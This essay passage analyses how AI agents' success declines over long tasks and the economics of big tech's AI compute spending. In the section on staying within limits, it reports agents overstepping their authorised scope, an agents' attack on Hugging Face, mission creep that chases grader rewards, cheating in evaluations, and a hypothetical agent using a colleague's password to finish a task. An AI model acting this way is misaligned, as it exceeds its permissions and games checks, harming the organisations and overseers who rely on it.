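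This finding need not contradict Hamilton's, even though models that err more after their own errors should become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues followed single runs from turn to turn, past the first error. Hamilton compared success rates on whole tasks of different lengths, so his curve depends on which tasks METR chose as well as on how agents behave during them.

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from Hamilton's work. His estimates of k stayed around 0.6 as the models improved, and only the overall failure rate fell. They conclude that the architecture determines the shape of the decline in success and that scale will not improve it. A person learns a job while doing it and so becomes less likely to fail in later hours, whereas a released model of any size has fixed parameters.

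As they acknowledge, the sample is small. It also can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the agents METR tests run on broadly similar models. Over the period Hamilton studied, developers added reasoning training as well as scale, and k didn't change with either. Taken at face value, the evidence counts against today's post-training as much as against scale.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its chance of failing never changes during any task, yet its average success rate falls only from 45% on four-hour tasks to 36% on eight-hour tasks. With a single half-life, it would have fallen to 20%. OpenAI's October figures are similar, at 46% and 35%. A mixture is a likely explanation, because OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved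 monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The formula would give the October figures a k of about 0.44, close to the human value, but that does not show that OpenAI's agents learn on the job as people do.

A better test would be to stop agents at fixed points in the same long tasks and count how many were still on course. If larger models trained with the same recipe went off course less and less often in the later stages, the claim about architecture would be wrong.

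### Finishing the job and staying within limits

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This shows that a developer can have a model capable of long work and still decide that it isn't fit to work alone. It doesn't prove that the model was worse than its predecessor, because OpenAI may have raised its standards after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

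OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Zvi found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. He says "mission creep" is common, and thinks the model pursues whatever an automated grader would reward. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

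Time horizons are based on whether agents finish their tasks, and exceeding their permissions can help them finish. An agent that can't log in to a database might use a colleague's password and complete the task. METR looks for cheating and rescores such runs, but its tests take place in closed environments with few people or systems to harm. In a company, somebody would have to notice the misused password, which gets harder as the work gets longer. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes.

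Longer jobs also give an agent more chances to overstep. Suppose an agent oversteps, on average, once in every 1,000 hours' worth of human work. It will overstep on about 0.8% of eight-hour jobs, but on 15% of jobs that would take a person a month, or 167 working hours. To keep the risk at 0.8% on the longer jobs, its rate of overstepping would have to fall about 21-fold, because the jobs are about 21 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months and companies hand over jobs to match, that rate has to halve every four months to keep the risk per job from rising.

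## Whether paying for the next tenfold increase makes sense when the timing is unknown

A company that pays for ten times as much compute can't know beforehand whether the larger model will be dependable enough to work alone. The purchase may still make sense, because such a model would be very valuable or because the compute is useful even without one. The compute's other uses explain much of the cloud companies' spending, though people who cite that spending as evidence that a jump is coming usually attribute it to the potential payoff from a dependable model.

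### What the companies have planned

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how much the four largest buyers expect to spend on data centres, chips and other capital in 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
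| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 630 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The Financial Times counted about $725 billion after the first-quarter results. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a higher total of $755 billion because it includes Oracle, although it uses older and lower forecasts for some of the other companies. The same five companies spent $381 billion in 2025.

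Not all of this money goes to AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion, and Amazon also mentioned robotics and satellites in the forecast it filed in February.

### A wager on AGI, or a response to demand

*The biggest bet in history*, the LessWrong post that treats the spending as proof of a belief in AGI, works out what the hardware would have to earn. It starts with $2.45 trillion of purchases by the five companies from 2024 to 2027. After depreciation, about $1.67 trillion of equipment is left. If that equipment loses 25% of its value each year and shareholders want a 15% return, it has to bring in

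(0.25 + 0.15) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $667 billion a year

on top of operating costs. The post assumes that the companies keep a third of whatever AI saves their customers. AI would then have to raise productivity by about 24% across the 59% of American wages that it could affect.

The calculation is useful, but it doesn't prove that the companies expect AGI. About 44% of the $2.45 trillion is an estimate of spending in 2027, for which no company had issued a formal forecast, so the companies have not committed all of it. The post also counts only American wages, though these companies sell all over the world. (Its figures for spending, depreciation and returns come from Wachter and Wachter, so the two sources don't confirm each other.)

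The investor David Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* in 2025 that only AGI could justify the data centres that companies were proposing for the next decade. He was referring to Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were mainly trying to sell existing models. When he wrote, Anthropic's annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion. By the second quarter of 2026 it was about $46 billion.

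The companies mostly talk about customers. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, and Amazon's had risen 39%. Fitzgerald, who tracks how often each company mentions superintelligence, counted no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter.

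Much of the demand also comes from outside the leading AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, image and video generation, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates suggest that even Meta, which has no large cloud business, used about half of its AI compute for these recommendation systems in mid-2025.

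Epoch's estimates show who uses the compute, but not how much of it runs finished models. Anthropic's stock market prospectus gives some idea for one customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Amazon is meeting present demand when it rents chips to Anthropic, but much of that demand is a bet that models will improve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the prospectus as a business plan built around AI that improves AI.

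Present demand would not cover the spending. Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions took in $77 billion in the third quarter, or about $307 billion a year, before costs and including customers who don't use AI. Even allowing for Microsoft, Oracle and advertising, that is far below the $667 billion in profit needed, so the companies must expect demand to grow substantially. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its cloud revenue could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Steady improvement and wider adoption could produce that growth, so the spending is good evidence that the companies expect a much larger market, but only weak evidence that they expect a sudden jump.

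### What the NBER paper infers

Wachter and Wachter, whose working paper the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published in June 2026, try to read beliefs about productivity from the spending itself. In their model, the amount of equipment that a company wants is proportional to how productive the equipment is. If companies suddenly want 2.7 times as much, they must think it has become 2.7 times as productive. The calculation goes as follows:

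1. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies had $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027, they invest a total of $2,452 billion.
3. This pays for a year's wear on the old stock, an expansion to m times its size, and three years' wear on the larger stock:

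620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m] = 2,452

This gives m ≈ 2.69, the increase in productivity at which the investment would break even. With a smaller increase, the companies would lose money.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would fall to about 2.4. The 2022 figure includes warehouses and offices. If only half of it was for AI, and the other half continued unchanged, m would rise to about 4.4. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company and get 2.0 for Amazon, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, which started from only $5 billion a year. Those figures support Cahn's exception for Amazon better than the one for Microsoft.

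Wachter and Wachter assume that companies are responding to a gain that had already happened before 2024. This rules out investment in anticipation of a jump during the years they use, so their paper can't show whether companies are investing for that reason. They acknowledge that if companies were investing partly in anticipation, the gain so far would be smaller.

The paper's predictions about further booms rely even less on the investment data. They assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold gain in 2029 and again in 2030, because 50% represents the greatest uncertainty. AI would then add about 5% to GDP by 2030 if neither boom arrives, 20% if one does and 58% if both do. These figures follow from the paper's assumptions and are not evidence that either boom will happen.

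The argument also depends on the companies being right on average. Wachter and Wachter discuss two ways they could be wrong. Managers might be caught up in a bubble, as telecom managers were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each company might be building for a market that only one of them can win, so that together they build too much even if AI is as productive as they think. Wachter and Wachter warn that if the boom doesn't materialise, this spending will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

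### The cost of not knowing when

Suppose that the next three tenfold increases in compute cost 1, 3 and 9 units, and that dependable agents will appear at one of them, with equal chances for each. A company that continues until they appear will spend 1, 4 or 13 units in total, so its expected cost is

(1 + 4 + 13) / 3 = 6

Now suppose there is also an even chance that none of the three is enough. In that case the company spends all 13 units and gets nothing, so the expected cost rises to

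½ × 6 + ½ × 13 = 9.5

Committing to all three wins the prize only half the time, so the prize must be worth more than 19 units to justify the commitment.

A company that can stop after a failure should instead decide on one increase at a time. Each failure raises the chance that the next increase succeeds, as in the earlier example with tickets in a hat, but the cost rises faster:

| Increase | Cost | Chance of success if the earlier ones failed | Prize needed to justify this increase |
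|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 in 6 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 1 in 5 | 15 |
| Third | 9 | 1 in 4 | 36 |

If the prize is worth 20 units, committing to all three tenfold increases has an expected profit of only 0.5 units, while paying for two and then stopping has an expected profit of about 3.2. So someone can reasonably favour paying for the next tenfold increase but oppose promising to pay for the two after it.

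Useful gains along the way make each increase easier to justify. If each larger model does today's work well enough to earn back half its cost, the prize required at every step halves, falling from 36 units to 18 for the third increase. If it earns back the whole cost, the company should buy the compute whether or not a jump ever comes. A cloud company whose customers are already waiting for capacity is roughly in this position.

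If the company could resell its hardware after a failure and recover 40% of the cost of the third increase, the prize needed for that increase would fall from 36 units to about 25. SpaceX's AI division has done something similar by renting capacity to Anthropic, in deals worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But one company can find a tenant when its rivals are short of compute. If all of them gave up on scaling at once, they would all be trying to rent out ageing chips and might find few tenants.

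The prize in these calculations is only the value that the company can keep. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article by Marcus, who expects model developers to end up with thin margins because they all sell nearly the same product. If a company keeps a third of the value it creates, it must create 57 units of value to earn a prize of 19. Competition also gives it a reason to keep spending, since it may lose existing customers if a rival wins the prize first.

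### Whether the companies could stop

A company saves less by stopping if it has already signed the contracts. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. That 80% is about nine years of Anthropic's revenue at the second-quarter rate.

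Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), but the company has to book capacity years before it knows what they will want. It is trying to move large customers to contracts with minimum payments, which would pass some of the risk on to them. Some of its own agreements are conditional, so it may eventually spend less than $807 billion, the largest published total (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

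Cahn identifies another drawback of committing to scale. Salaries at large laboratories draw researchers out of PhD programmes, and the laboratories favour ideas that produce results within one to three years. If dependable agents need a new method, spending money on the third increase might delay those agents.

### Money, electricity and chips

The four largest buyers are close to the limit of what they can fund from their own earnings. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on their results, puts their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion and their cash from operations at $498 billion. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had cash left after its investments, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and Alphabet and Meta planned to raise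 $85 billion and $95 billion by selling shares.

They can also borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that these four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. Companies this profitable can probably finance a gap of that size for a year or two, but investors are getting nervous. The four lost about $900 billion in market value in a day after announcing their third-quarter results.

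Electricity may be harder to get quickly. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that the company's compute quadrupled each year while its power only tripled, because chips became more efficient. At those rates, compute grows tenfold in about 1.7 years and needs about six times the power, or 12 gigawatts. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which is consistent with this. Wachter and Wachter use a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt and cite an estimate as high as $40 billion, so the extra 10 gigawatts would cost between $125 billion and $400 billion.

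If each tenfold increase needs six times the power of the last, and the cost per gigawatt stays the same, the costs in the example should be 1, 6 and 36 units instead of 1, 3 and 9. The prize that would justify paying for all three increases then rises from 19 units to 60.

Spending more doesn't guarantee that computing capacity will arrive on time, either. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers provided capacity late. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of delays in connecting data centres to the grid and of shortages of chips and other equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). In June 2026, the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of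 renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

For now, the leading laboratories can grow faster than the total supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch's example, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if worldwide spending more than doubled annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The next tenfold increase therefore looks affordable, but the third may depend on the economic gains that it is supposed to bring.

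Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop if spending levels off, because companies would keep adding chips, the chips would improve, and researchers could look for better methods with the compute they had. But each tenfold increase in compute would take longer. If a laboratory's compute only doubled each year, the next tenfold increase would take 3.3 years. Equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year would then be worth 39% of its original price.
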